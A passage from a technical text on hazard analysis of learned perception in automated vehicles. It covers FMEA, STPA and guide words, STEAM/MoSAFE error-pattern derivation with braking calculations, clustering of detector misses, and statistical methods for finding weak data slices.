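The severity scores remain subjective, however. Gao and colleagues rate a stop sign read as "go right" at 0, meaning no safety risk, although the car might then drive through the junction without stopping. On a second dataset, they rate a stop sign read as "front or right" at 1. The ranking of voting schemes also depends on how many points a severe error gets. One of their other schemes made 16 severe and 27 minor errors, while another made 14 and 47. With 10 points per severe error and 1 per minor error, both total 187. At 5 points per severe error the first scheme looks safer, and at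 20 the second does. The measured probabilities reflect how often each sign appears in the test set, which may differ from how often a car encounters it on the road.

A team can limit the effect of unreliable ratings by basing severity on a quantity it can calculate, such as impact speed, and by analysing every failure mode that could kill someone, however low the product of its ratings. The team then uses the product only to decide the order of the work.

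FMEA also has difficulty with interactions, because it normally follows one cause at a time. In the Tempe collision, the danger came from the software changing its classification of an object combined with discarding the old record after a change of class. An analyst who took the components one by one might have rated the changing classification as minor, since the software was still reporting an object in roughly the right place. Discarding the record could also have seemed reasonable, because pedestrians and cars move differently. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), which applies STPA to an automated-vehicle project at the supplier Continental, lists faulty interactions between components, along with software failure and human error, among the hazards that FMEA does not address adequately.

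### Control loops

STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen even when every part works, if the system gives the wrong command for the circumstances. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes five steps: define the accidents to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, find scenarios that could cause those actions, and derive safety requirements.

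In the pedestrian example, the planner is the controller and braking is the control action. The brakes slow the car, the camera records the new situation, and the detector and tracker update the planner's picture of the road. STPA then asks four questions about the brake command:

- **Missing.** When is it dangerous not to brake? When a pedestrian is crossing in the car's path.
- **Wrongly given.** When is braking itself dangerous? When the lane is clear and another vehicle follows closely.
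- **Mistimed.** How late is too late? In this example, when the pedestrian is less than 16 m away as braking starts.
- **Wrong duration.** When is it dangerous to stop braking? Before the pedestrian has left the car's path.

For each answer, the analyst looks for possible causes. The planner may release the brakes too soon because a van hides the pedestrian and the tracker drops the track, or because the pedestrian pauses and the prediction component treats the pause as giving way. In the second case, the detector and tracker have made no error. One possible requirement is that the car keeps braking until the tracker has followed the pedestrian out of the car's path or the lane has been visibly clear for a set time.

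The question about duration applies to the Waymo collision at the intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand, because the unsafe action was ending the stop too soon. If the control structure had included the officer as a source of orders to the car, the analysts would have had to ask when such an order ends. However, the right diagram is easier to draw after a collision, and no procedure in STPA guarantees that analysts will include the officer.

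STPA also has no step for ranking its results, so a team that identifies 200 unsafe control actions must prioritise them another way.

### How the results compare

In the pedestrian example, the methods have different blind spots:

| Method | Starting point | Finds | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Each output of the detector | Late, intermittent, misclassified and phantom pedestrians | A planner that misuses a correct output; mistakes made during development |
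| FMEA | Each part or pipeline stage | Gaps in labelling; an overloaded computer | Deviations that are dangerous only in combination |
| STPA | Each command to the car | Brakes released too soon; a correct detection that leads to no braking | Particular image conditions, such as flickering light; which problem to fix first |

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher used FMEA and found 21 hazards, while another used STPA and found 22. The team counted 30 distinct hazards across both analyses and concluded that the methods deliver similar results.

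The two methods found similar numbers of hazards, but the lists overlap less than that conclusion implies. The text gives 13 shared hazards, whereas the detailed comparison matches 13 FMEA hazards to only 11 from STPA, because some STPA hazards are broader. Half of the STPA list, including the three entries for unnecessary automatic braking, therefore has no counterpart in the FMEA. Only the FMEA includes an operating system that performs badly and an attacker who poses as a sensor.

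Some of the difference may come from how the findings were matched. The comparison treats "erroneous radar and camera" as unique to FMEA and incorrect input from object detection as unique to STPA, though these look like the same problem. The difference may also come partly from the analysts. Each method had only one, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the person using it. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience, while the STPA analyst had about five years in research. In practice, one analysis by one person can miss a large share of what a second would find.

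*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) also examines emergency braking, but uses a model of whether people would accept and use each method. The results help a manager choose a method for a team, though they don't show which method finds more errors.

Researchers disagree about which method suits learned components best. Qi and colleagues consider STPA arguably more effective than HAZOP for such complex systems. Molloy and McDermid find STPA useful for analysing the whole vehicle, but prefer guide words for perception, where the analysis concerns how information goes wrong. The second view is more useful here because it matches each method to the work it does well. A team can use STPA to identify dangerous commands, guide words to list the detector errors that could lead to them, and FMEA to look for mistakes in the hardware and the development process.

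### A network has no parts to fail

A more basic objection applies to all methods that analyse a component's internal parts. An engineer can say what happens when a brake seal leaks because the seal has a function. But a detector may have tens of millions of weights, and no single weight is responsible for recognising legs, so listing "this weight is too high" as a failure mode would be uninformative.

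The simplest approach is to analyze only the network's outputs. Guide words work this way, and so does the FMEA by Gao and colleagues, which treats sign recognition as a single item. This is enough to list errors but gives little information about their causes.

Another reply is to analyse how the network was developed. People choose the training images, write the labelling instructions and set the training goals, and engineers can describe the failure modes of each activity. Qi and colleagues extend STPA to cover these activities by drawing control loops for development. Only two of the 31 earlier STPA papers they surveyed modelled development. They apply the extended analysis to an emergency-braking system trained in simulation by reinforcement learning. It identifies an incomplete reward function as an unsafe action by the developer, which an analysis of the finished car would not reveal.

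Qi and colleagues also draw loops between the layers of the network, but these are less convincing. One resulting entry is that a filter may be too large and so extract too little information from the image. Filter size is a design choice, and a developer can find out whether it is bad only by measuring how well the whole network performs. The entry also doesn't indicate which pedestrians the detector would miss. Qi and colleagues report that their method identifies hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA only "partially", but these are their own judgments, not backed by a count of hazards or an independent team. They also rate their method as slower and harder to use. The loops for development are probably worth the extra time and effort, but it is still unclear whether the loops inside the network are.

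### A worked case under ISO/PAS 8800

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* follows one error from hazard to requirements. In its example, a driver-assistance feature allows hands-off driving only on motorways, and a learned component determines whether the car is on one. If the component wrongly classifies a road beside the motorway as the motorway, the feature becomes available where it cannot drive safely, and the car may leave its lane and hit another vehicle.

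The ISO 26262 rating combines severity, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. All three score 2 here, which leads to a QM rating and no special safety measures. The ISO 21448 assessment uses the same severity and controllability scores, and because both are above zero, it requires further study of the remaining risk however rarely the situation arises. The analysis then traces the hazard to a latent problem in what the component learned and derives nine requirements. It recommends FMEA, HAZOP and STPA among other methods, but the example uses only a cause tree, a diagram that works backwards from the collision.

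Guide words would have improved the result. One requirement has the component calculate at least five times a second how confident it is that the car is on a suitable road. If the score falls below 0.80 "at any instant", the car must alert the driver to take over and start slowing down. Applying the guide word "intermittent" to this score shows that brief dips could cause false alarms. At five scores a second, the component produces 18,000 an hour, so if one in 1,000 wrongly falls below the limit, the driver gets 18 false alarms an hour and would soon ignore them. The requirement should probably specify how long the score must stay low before the car responds, if the car can safely wait that long.

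Another requirement sets a minimum of 99 per cent correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. At five outputs a second, a 1 per cent error rate gives 1,800 false outputs in ten hours. The two limits agree only if the second counts whole episodes of misclassification instead of single outputs, which the requirement doesn't specify.

### Drafting with language models

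Engineers might use a language model to fill in hundreds of table cells. One of the 31 papers in the survey by Qi and colleagues did this in a 2023 case study, using ChatGPT for STPA of an automated vehicle.

Gao and colleagues tested a narrower task. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, their severity table and the record of each network's mistakes, and asked it to set the weights for the joint decision. Its weights led to 13 severe errors, against 11 with the calculated weights, and 42 minor errors against 24. Overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 98.5 per cent against 98.4. The gap in severe errors is too small to mean much, and current models are far stronger. There was also little reason to use a language model, because a formula solved the task directly. A better use is to propose errors that the people doing the analysis haven't thought of, which this experiment didn't test.

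A team that wants to test a model's hazard list needs a fair human baseline. In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, the FMEA covered only half of the hazards that STPA found, so a model that reproduces half of an expert's list may be doing no worse than a second expert with a different method. The team will learn more by counting the valid hazards that the model adds, the invalid ones that people must spend time rejecting, and the serious ones that it leaves out. The analysts should complete their own tables for a few scenarios before they see the model's draft. Otherwise they may check only the rows it contains and overlook what is missing, such as the police officer.

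## Working back from a dangerous manoeuvre to the errors that cause it

A HAZOP table can list "intermittent detection" as a possible error, but an engineer writing a requirement also needs to know how many missed frames are too many. One missed frame is rarely dangerous, because the car can compensate by braking slightly harder afterwards. In the low-sun example, 15 missed frames were harmless and 20 led to a collision, but that calculation covered only consecutive misses at the start. A 15-second approach at ten frames a second has 150 frames, and the detector can find or miss the stopped car in each, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible sequences, far too many to simulate.

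Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, avoid this problem by starting with a dangerous manoeuvre, such as failing to brake. They use a simple model of the scene to calculate how much of the manoeuvre causes a crash, then work backwards through the planner and the tracker to the detector errors that could produce it. They call this procedure MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) and the error model behind it STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model).

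### Errors as patterns over time

ISO 21448 describes how a functional insufficiency can lead to hazardous behaviour, but it has no terms for an error's duration or size. STEAM adds them. A hazardous error sequence is a specific series of errors that leads to hazardous behaviour, such as misses in frames 125 to 149. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of these sequences, such as "at least 19 misses in 150 frames". A hazardous behaviour pattern describes a class of hazardous vehicle behaviours, such as "no braking for at least two seconds in total". Effort metrics, such as those in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), instead rate observed errors by the braking they would require, which is more useful for ranking them.

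STEAM also sorts the conditions in a scene by whether they affect the harm and whether they affect the sensor data. The presence of a stopped car affects both. Analysts can leave the car's colour out of the crash model because it affects only the camera image, and they can leave road friction out of the detector tests because it affects only the stopping distance. Conditions that affect only the harm can still be correlated with those that affect only the sensor data. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that poor visibility from rain is more likely when the road is slippery. A team that multiplies the two probabilities as if they were independent will underestimate the risk.

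### How long the car can go without braking

In the worked example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a stopped car and should stop 5 m short of it. Normal braking is 1 m/s² and maximum braking is 8 m/s². At 1 m/s² the moving car needs 112.5 m and 15 seconds to stop, so in the model the stopped car is 117.5 m ahead.

At every moment, the planner calculates the constant braking that would stop the car at the right place:

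a = v² / (2(d − 5)),

where v is the car's speed and d its distance from the stopped car. If a is below 1 m/s², the car doesn't brake yet and may accelerate to its top speed of 15 m/s. Between 1 and 8 m/s², it brakes at exactly a. If a reaches 8 m/s², or the car is still moving within the last 5 m, it brakes at 8 m/s². Without any errors, this rule produces steady braking at 1 m/s² and a safe stop.

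The rule also corrects small errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate that a car which always brakes 14 per cent less than the rule requires overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm, because the required braking increases as the shortfall accumulates. A speed reading about 7 per cent too low would cause this underbraking. Interrupting the braking altogether is more serious.

To find out how long braking must be interrupted before contact is possible, the analyst adds a switch to the model that turns off braking for chosen periods. The analyst assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates at 1 m/s² during an interruption whenever it is below 15 m/s. The shortest interruption that can cause contact is 1.97 seconds.

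A short calculation reproduces this figure. Suppose the interruption starts when the car has slowed to speed v. The car is then v²/2 + 5 metres from the stopped car. After τ seconds of acceleration its speed is v + τ, and it needs (v + τ)²/16 metres to stop at full braking. It just touches the stopped car if

v²/2 + 5 = vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16,

which gives τ = (4/3)√(v² + 5) − v. This is smallest at v ≈ 2.5 m/s, where τ ≈ 1.97 s. The worst moment therefore comes near the end of the approach, when the car is about 8 m from the stopped car and has almost come to rest. The same interruption at the start would only raise the required braking from 1 to about 1.4 m/s².

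Longer interruptions can cause faster impacts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima match the impact speeds to the severity classes of ISO 26262, using injury statistics for belted front-seat occupants:

| Worst possible severity | Impact speed | Total time without braking |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | – | Under 1.97 s |
| S0, no injuries | Up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s |
| S1, light or moderate injuries | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s |
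| S2, severe injuries, survival probable | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s |
| S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries | 10.3 to 15 m/s | 3.57 to 7.83 s |

At 7.83 seconds, the car never brakes. The classes are conservative because the injury statistics depend on the abrupt change in the car's speed in a collision, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima set equal to the full impact speed. This is nearly right when the car hits a lorry, but the change is only about half as large when it hits a car of the same mass.

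However, the boundary between S2 and S3 looks wrong. If braking ends when the car is travelling at 6.9 m/s, 29 m from the stopped car, then at the model's acceleration it hits that car at 10.3 m/s after 3.37 seconds. The other boundaries agree with the model, so this one is probably a mistake. A team that copied it would class some potentially fatal interruptions in braking as less severe.

The table gives total times because braking can fail more than once in an approach. In one example, interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds together lead to an impact at 6 m/s, which a single interruption of 2.39 seconds could also cause. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem, which they state without proof, that a single interruption at the worst moment is always at least as bad as several with the same total length. If the theorem holds, an analyst only has to add up the time without braking.

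### From missing braking to missed detections

The 1.97 seconds contain 19 complete frames, and the longest approach contains 150. In this model, a car that fails to brake in fewer than 19 of those 150 frames therefore cannot hit the stopped car. The next step is to find the detector errors that could stop the car from braking in 19 or more frames.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima use an idea from program verification, the weakest precondition, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in the 1970s. They use the term to mean all the inputs that lead to a given result, and only those. For example, if an alarm sounds above 30 degrees, its weakest precondition is "any temperature above 30". "Above 40" would leave out some temperatures that set off the alarm, and "above 20" would include some that don't.

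If the tracker reports no object, the planner treats the road as clear up to the sensor's range. The braking rule then gives a value below 1 m/s², so the car doesn't brake. In this model, the car doesn't brake in a frame if and only if that frame has no track, so "no braking in at least 19 frames" is equivalent to "no track in at least 19 frames".

Because the tracker bridges short gaps in detection, the effect of a miss depends on whether the detector also missed the object in nearby frames. This makes the exact set of dangerous sequences difficult to write down, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a larger set that includes it and is easy to describe. Their tracker never adds misses, which means that 19 frames without a track require at least 19 missed detections. The larger set is therefore every sequence with "19 or more misses in 150 frames", and fewer than 19 misses cannot cause a collision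 in this scenario.

The pattern deliberately includes harmless sequences. Thirty isolated misses fit it, although a tracker that bridges nine frames would keep every one of them from affecting the planner. Nineteen misses at the start also fit it, though the car has ample room to recover. Including these sequences is safe because the pattern also contains all the dangerous ones. If the team shows that the pattern occurs in at most one approach in a million, the dangerous sequences can't occur more often than that. However, a good detector may fail the requirement because of harmless misses.

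The analysis stops at the detector because nobody can derive which images would make a large neural network miss a car 19 times. The team has to use tests to estimate how likely this pattern of misses is, separately for conditions such as fog or unusual vehicles. It later combines these probabilities with how often each situation occurs to get a collision rate.

### When the tracker makes things worse

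The claim that a tracker never adds misses depends on how quickly it restores a lost track. In the model, one detection restores the track immediately, but the tracker in the low-sun example needs three detections in a row. Once it has lost the stopped car, one miss every three frames is enough to prevent confirmation. Seven misses can therefore leave the planner without a track for 19 frames, plus two more before the third detection arrives. Even if losing the track took nine misses, the total is only 16 misses, so the limit of 19 would be unsafe. The analyst would have to repeat the backward step with the confirmation rule in the model.

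Simulations suggest that slow recovery can lead to collisions. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines a car following another on a motorway. When the car in front disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average.

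The model also assumes that the tracker's distance estimate stays exact while it bridges a gap in detections. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) tested seven trackers on recordings from a robot moving among pedestrians in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*. After one second without detections, the best tracker still had the right person in roughly the right place in 45 per cent of cases, and the second best in 37 per cent. The other five managed less than 1 per cent, partly because their settings ended the output sooner. A stopped car's position is easier to predict than a walking person's, so these figures probably overstate the problem for the example, but they are a serious objection to making the same assumption for pedestrians.

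### A check on a real driving stack

Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared their predictions with WISE-ADS, a complete driving stack from the University of Waterloo, which they ran in a detailed simulator of a 2015 Lincoln MKZ. They adjusted the model to this car's braking, acceleration and delays. The model predicted that the car could tolerate seven missed frames, or 16 if it had already detected the stopped car, because the tracker can fill in for nine missed frames.

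They then deleted between 23 and 27 consecutive detections at the moment the model identified as worst, with 100 runs for each number. No runs ended in a collision at 23 missed frames, 17 per cent did at 24, and all did at 27. The model overestimated the danger mainly because the simulated car accelerated less during the interruption than the model assumes. All 500 runs took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer, and a search without the model's guidance would probably have needed far more.

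From this, Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that the team can limit the crash risk by limiting the probability of 24 or more misses in 56 frames, the length of this approach. That gives up some of the method's main advantage. A true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent is still compatible with no collisions in 100 runs, and the runs covered only unbroken sequences of misses at one moment. A cautious team would instead limit the probability of 17 or more misses, since 16 are safe according to the model, or improve the acceleration model and recalculate.

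### Why average miss rates mislead

As with the stop signs, a detector can meet an average rate and still miss some objects in every frame. The binomial formula shows how much this matters for a dangerous pattern. Suppose a detector misses the stopped car in 5 per cent of frames, and every miss is independent of the others. An approach of 150 frames then has 7.5 misses on average. The probability of k misses is

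C(150, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(150, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 150. Adding this up from k = 19 to 150 gives about 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent of approaches. Now suppose the detector never sees 5 per cent of cars, perhaps because of their shape or paint, and always sees the rest. The average rate is still 5 per cent, but the dangerous pattern occurs in 5 per cent of approaches, about 260 times as often.

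The next table adds two cases in between. Its last column assumes a tracker that keeps a track through nine missed frames and restores a lost track after one detection.

| How the 5 per cent of misses are distributed | Approaches with 19 or more missed frames | Approaches with 19 or more frames without a track |
|---|---|---|
| Independently over all frames | 0.02% | Practically none |
| 1% of cars never seen, the others missed in 4% of frames | 1% | 1% |
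| 5% of cars never seen, the others always seen | 5% | 5% |
| 20% of cars missed in a random quarter of frames, the others always seen | 20% | Practically none |

In the last row, the simple pattern occurs in a fifth of approaches even though the tracker bridges nearly all the misses. A team with such a detector should count only the misses the tracker fails to bridge, or use a pattern for consecutive misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima found consecutive patterns useful for some other scenarios they modelled.

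Salay and colleagues' analysis of PointPillars, a lidar detector, in a car with a top speed of 40 km/h illustrates how much the independence assumption can matter. The car's hardest braking, 2.86 m/s², is only slightly above its comfortable braking of 2 m/s², so an interruption of 0.48 seconds can cause a crash. This interruption lasts five frames, and the tracker bridges nine missed frames, so the dangerous pattern is 14 or more misses in up to 55 frames. Assuming independent misses, they estimated that this pattern occurs in no more than about one in 10,000 approaches.

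Nearly 90 per cent of that figure comes from crowded scenes, although the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower there (4.5 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent in other scenes). The test data contained only 67 suitable frames from crowded scenes, so the calculation had to allow for a rate of up to 11 per cent. More test data could reduce the estimate without any change to the detector.

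But more data of the same kind would not show whether the misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If 1 per cent of stopped cars were of this kind, the dangerous pattern would occur in at least one approach in 100, a hundred times their estimate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the figures of nine and five frames for a camera-based detector. Teams that borrow such figures should first check that their own car has the same speed, brakes and tracker.

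Several studies suggest that real misses cluster. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) describes a detector for processing lidar recordings after the drive. It missed only 0.48 per cent of about a million vehicle objects, but the missed objects mostly had very few lidar points and tended to be in view only briefly. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) ran a common lidar detector on the public nuScenes dataset and found that 15 per cent of test frames contained at least one missed road user in a corridor ahead of the car. They trained a monitor to recognise such frames from the detector's internal signals. Given one frame with a miss and one without, it ranked them correctly about 69 per cent of the time, and it did almost as well when predicting misses 1.5 seconds ahead. Misses that persist from frame to frame would explain this, as the researchers note, though a scene that stays difficult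 could have the same effect.

Clustering of misses also affects collisions directly. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of detection gaps affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if each gap was short enough. A test report should therefore include the distribution of misses per approach and the longest gaps, which requires recordings of whole approaches rather than separate images.

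### What the number 19 depends on

The limit of 19 misses holds for one speed, one road surface and one braking rule. The basic model also leaves out response time. If the planner and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, as in the low-sun example, that delay counts as part of the interruption and the limit falls to 16. If standing water and worn tyres reduce the maximum braking to 2 m/s², an interruption of 1.29 seconds is enough to cause contact, and the limit falls to 12. A team needs to calculate the limit for the worst conditions in the operational design domain.

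The model also covers only one scenario at a time and detects only collisions with the stopped car. An approach that ends with braking at 8 m/s² counts as safe, even though a driver close behind might not be able to stop. Detecting that collision requires a second model that includes a following vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled six scenarios, including a slower vehicle merging ahead, a car that starts moving when it should wait behind another, and a failure to give way at a junction with stop signs. They left steering errors to future work.

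Errors can also coincide. A speed reading that is too low makes the car brake too little, so it can tolerate fewer missed detections. If both problems are rare and independent, the team can add their probabilities and ignore the chance of both occurring together. The team must still calculate the limit on misses for the largest speed error it regards as normal, because the limit of 19 assumes an exact speed reading.

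### When the planner is learned

Engineers can work back through the planner because they can read its braking rule and see that a missing track always means no braking. A learned planner has no such readable rule. If it still receives a list of objects, the team can delete the stopped car from the list for different numbers of frames and run closed-loop simulations. These give a statistical estimate for the cases tested, but not the guarantee for all sequences. The theorem about unbroken interruptions may also fail, because a learned planner might brake late whenever an object flickers, which would make scattered misses more dangerous than a single gap.

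The vehicle-level calculation is still useful, because a car that stops braking for two seconds has the same momentum whatever software controls it. But the 1.97-second figure also depends on the car braking at up to 8 m/s² as soon as the planner receives the object again. The team has to test whether the learned planner brakes this way.

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, offer a partial substitute for the backward step. They insert a hypothetical object at many positions on the road and record where it would change the planner's action. They use this test to choose which parts of a camera image to process at high resolution, but an analyst could use it to find where a missed object would matter. For simple braking rules and for planners that choose among fixed trajectories, they prove that their procedure leads to the same action as processing the whole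 image at high resolution, provided that detection works as well on parts of the image as on the whole and that the chosen parts cover all the positions that matter. For other planners, including learned ones, the procedure is only an approximation. The test examines one moment at a time, so it cannot show how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

An end-to-end model may have no list of objects to delete from. Czarnecki and Kuwajima state that their backward reasoning does not apply to systems that consist mainly of neural networks. Some end-to-end models produce an object list, but the planner may also use information that is missing from it. According to *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the research model UniAD still responds internally to road users that its tracker has missed. Counting 19 misses in the tracker's output could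 therefore overstate the danger, and a correct list would not prove that the planner uses it. For such a model, the team can set limits on the vehicle's behaviour, such as the total time without braking, and has to search for violations in closed-loop simulation.

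## Finding the kinds of input on which perception fails

A detector's miss rate can vary greatly between kinds of pedestrian, and an average doesn't show this variation. Suppose a detector misses 200 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set, or 2 per cent. If 60 of those misses are among the 300 people standing behind parked cars, the detector misses 20 per cent of that group and only 1.4 per cent of everyone else. The average also depends on how common each kind of pedestrian is. In a district where 15 per cent of pedestrians stand behind parked cars, the same detector would miss 4.2 per cent overall.

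Machine-learning researchers call a group of inputs that share some characteristic a slice. To find slices on which perception fails, engineers can label the data with attributes they already consider important, or they can have an algorithm cluster the errors and then work out what the errors in each cluster have in common. Labelled attributes give results that a safety team can act on, while clustering can find groups that nobody thought to list.

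### Testing known attributes

The attribute route has five steps:

1. List attributes from the operational design domain, such as weather, distance, clothing and occlusion (how much of the person something else hides).
2. Label every pedestrian in the test set with them.
3. Run the detector and record a hit or a miss for each pedestrian.
4. Calculate the miss rate for every attribute value and combination of values.
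5. Rank the groups, check that chance doesn't explain them, and look at the images.

The number of groups grows quickly. Nine yes/no attributes give 18 single values, 144 pairs and 672 triples.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, automated most of this work. They cut each pedestrian out of the image and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to label age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. A search algorithm called SliceLine then tried every value and every pair, and ranked the groups by

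score = α(e_S − e) / e − (1 − α)(N − n) / n.

Here e_S is the miss rate in the group, e is the overall miss rate, n is the size of the group, and N is the size of the test set. With α = 0.95, the group of people behind parked cars has a score of 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 32.3 ≈ 6.9.

The second term penalises small groups, which can hide a real weakness. If the test set contains 30 wheelchair users and the detector misses six, their miss rate is also 20 per cent, and chance would produce a result that bad only about one time in 40,000. Yet the group scores −8, and SliceLine's default minimum size of 1 per cent of the data would exclude it anyway. A team should name such road users in advance and test them separately.

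The next table lists one weak group for each of three models, two tested on road images and one on railway images. The miss rates are corrected for wrong labels.

| Model and dataset | Weak group | People in group | Miss rate in group | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | Occluded, labelled "not blurry" | 319 | 22% | 6% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | Labelled adult with dark skin | 690 | 10% | 1.5% |
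| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | Labelled young | 541 | 87% | 64% |

Gannamaneni and colleagues left out pedestrians who appear small in the image, partly because CLIP labels them poorly and partly because they are usually far away and so may matter less. How much they matter depends on speed, since a fast car has to detect people while they still look small. A team therefore needs to test separately how well the system detects pedestrians at different distances.

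An attribute can also be too coarse. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared eight pedestrian detectors and found that hiding the lower body degraded detection 1.73 times as much as hiding the upper body. Results grouped by a yes-or-no occlusion label average over this difference. The paper also found that risk was highest for people seen from the side, as most people crossing in front of a car are.

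### When the labels are wrong

Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 images per label by hand and estimated that 48 per cent of the "not blurry" labels in BDD100k and 55 per cent of the "dark skin" labels in Cityscapes were right. All five of the weakest groups in BDD100k include the "not blurry" label. The apparent weaknesses linked to these two labels are leads for further checking more than established findings.

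Wrong labels usually make a weakness look smaller than it is. Suppose a labeller marks 300 pedestrians as standing behind parked cars, but only 150 of them are. If the perception system misses about 30 of those 150 and two of the others, the measured miss rate is about 11 per cent, while the true rate for pedestrians behind parked cars is about 20 per cent.

If the team knows how reliable the labels are, it can correct for this. Let p be the share of "yes" labels that are right, q the share of "no" labels that are right, and m₁ and m₀ the miss rates measured in the two labelled groups. The true rate is then

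(q·m₁ − (1 − p)·m₀) / (p + q − 1).

In the parked-car example, this recovers the 20 per cent. But the result becomes unstable when the labels are little better than guesses, because the denominator approaches zero. For blur in BDD100k, p is 0.48 and q is 0.71, so the denominator is 0.19. Measured miss rates of 7 and 5 per cent would then give a corrected rate of 12 per cent. An error of 0.06 in p, which could easily occur when only 60 images are checked, would change that to 11 or 16 per cent, depending on its direction. For one group in the railway dataset, the published differences imply a corrected miss rate of 110 per cent, which Gannamaneni and colleagues list as 100.

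The formula also assumes that the detector's misses are independent of the labeller's mistakes, although both probably have trouble with the same dim or half-hidden people. The correction did help in a test on celebrity portraits with known attributes, where a classifier failed to recognise 69 per cent of the women in hats as people. The estimate from CLIP's labels was 38 per cent, and the correction raised it to 61. But for people in hats without beards, the corrected estimate was 69 per cent when the true figure was 51.

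It is safer to use automatic labels only to find candidate groups, and then have people relabel the images in those groups. At ten seconds an image, one person could check all 997 pedestrians in the "dark skin" group in under three hours.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can label many more attributes than CLIP can label reliably. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 232 road, weather and visibility conditions, with ten images per condition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 73 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 72 per cent and the weakest model 45 per cent.

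The wording of the prompt made a bigger difference. GPT-4o's result ranged from 22 to 73 per cent. It did best with five separate prompts that required explicit reasoning, including one for signs and one for weather. It did worst when it first had to identify the type of road, because a mistake there ruled out correct answers later.

Each image had only one recorded condition, so the test could not count false labels, which dilute a group. Ünal and colleagues consider the models usable for offline work under human oversight. Newer models probably do better, but a team still has to measure both kinds of labelling mistake on its own images.

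### False alarms from testing many groups

A search through many groups will find some that look weak only by chance. If a team tests 1,000 groups with no real weakness at the 5 per cent significance level, it will get about 50 false alarms. If the data also contain 20 groups that really are weak, and the test finds them all, about 50 of the 70 alarms will be false. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that small samples make this worse. If a detector misses 2 per cent of people overall, with no real difference between groups, it will still miss three or more people in about one in 46 groups of 30, giving those groups a measured miss rate of at least 10 per cent.

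The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With 1,000 groups, a result counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than once in 20,000 times. This prevents nearly all false alarms, but it also misses many real weaknesses.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of false alarms among the flagged groups instead. For each of m groups, the team calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the group were harmless. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.1 × k/m, and flags the first k groups. On average, about 90 per cent of the flags should then be correct. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) treats this looser limit as sufficient for flagging, because a false flag does less damage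 than a false certificate of good performance. In a car project, a false flag might lead to a few days of unnecessary investigation. A claim that the detector is adequate in every group needs the stricter control.

*SubROC* (2025) adds a second safeguard by searching for weak groups in one part of the data and testing them on another. Only the candidates from the search need testing, so the correction for multiple testing can be milder. The test compares each candidate with 1,000 random subsets of the same size. That number cannot establish a p-value much below 0.001, so a team with hundreds of candidates will need more subsets.

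No correction helps if the team counts the same person many times. As with the stop signs, the team should count encounters instead of frames and keep all the frames from one drive in the same part of the data.

### Clustering the errors

A neural network converts an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, before it produces an answer. Similar images tend to have similar embeddings, so misses that lie close together may have something in common. An early method, Spotlight, searched for such clusters in the embeddings of the network under test. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, used CLIP's embeddings for images, because CLIP places pictures and phrases in the same space. Their method has three steps:

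1. **Embed.** Convert every test image into its embedding z.
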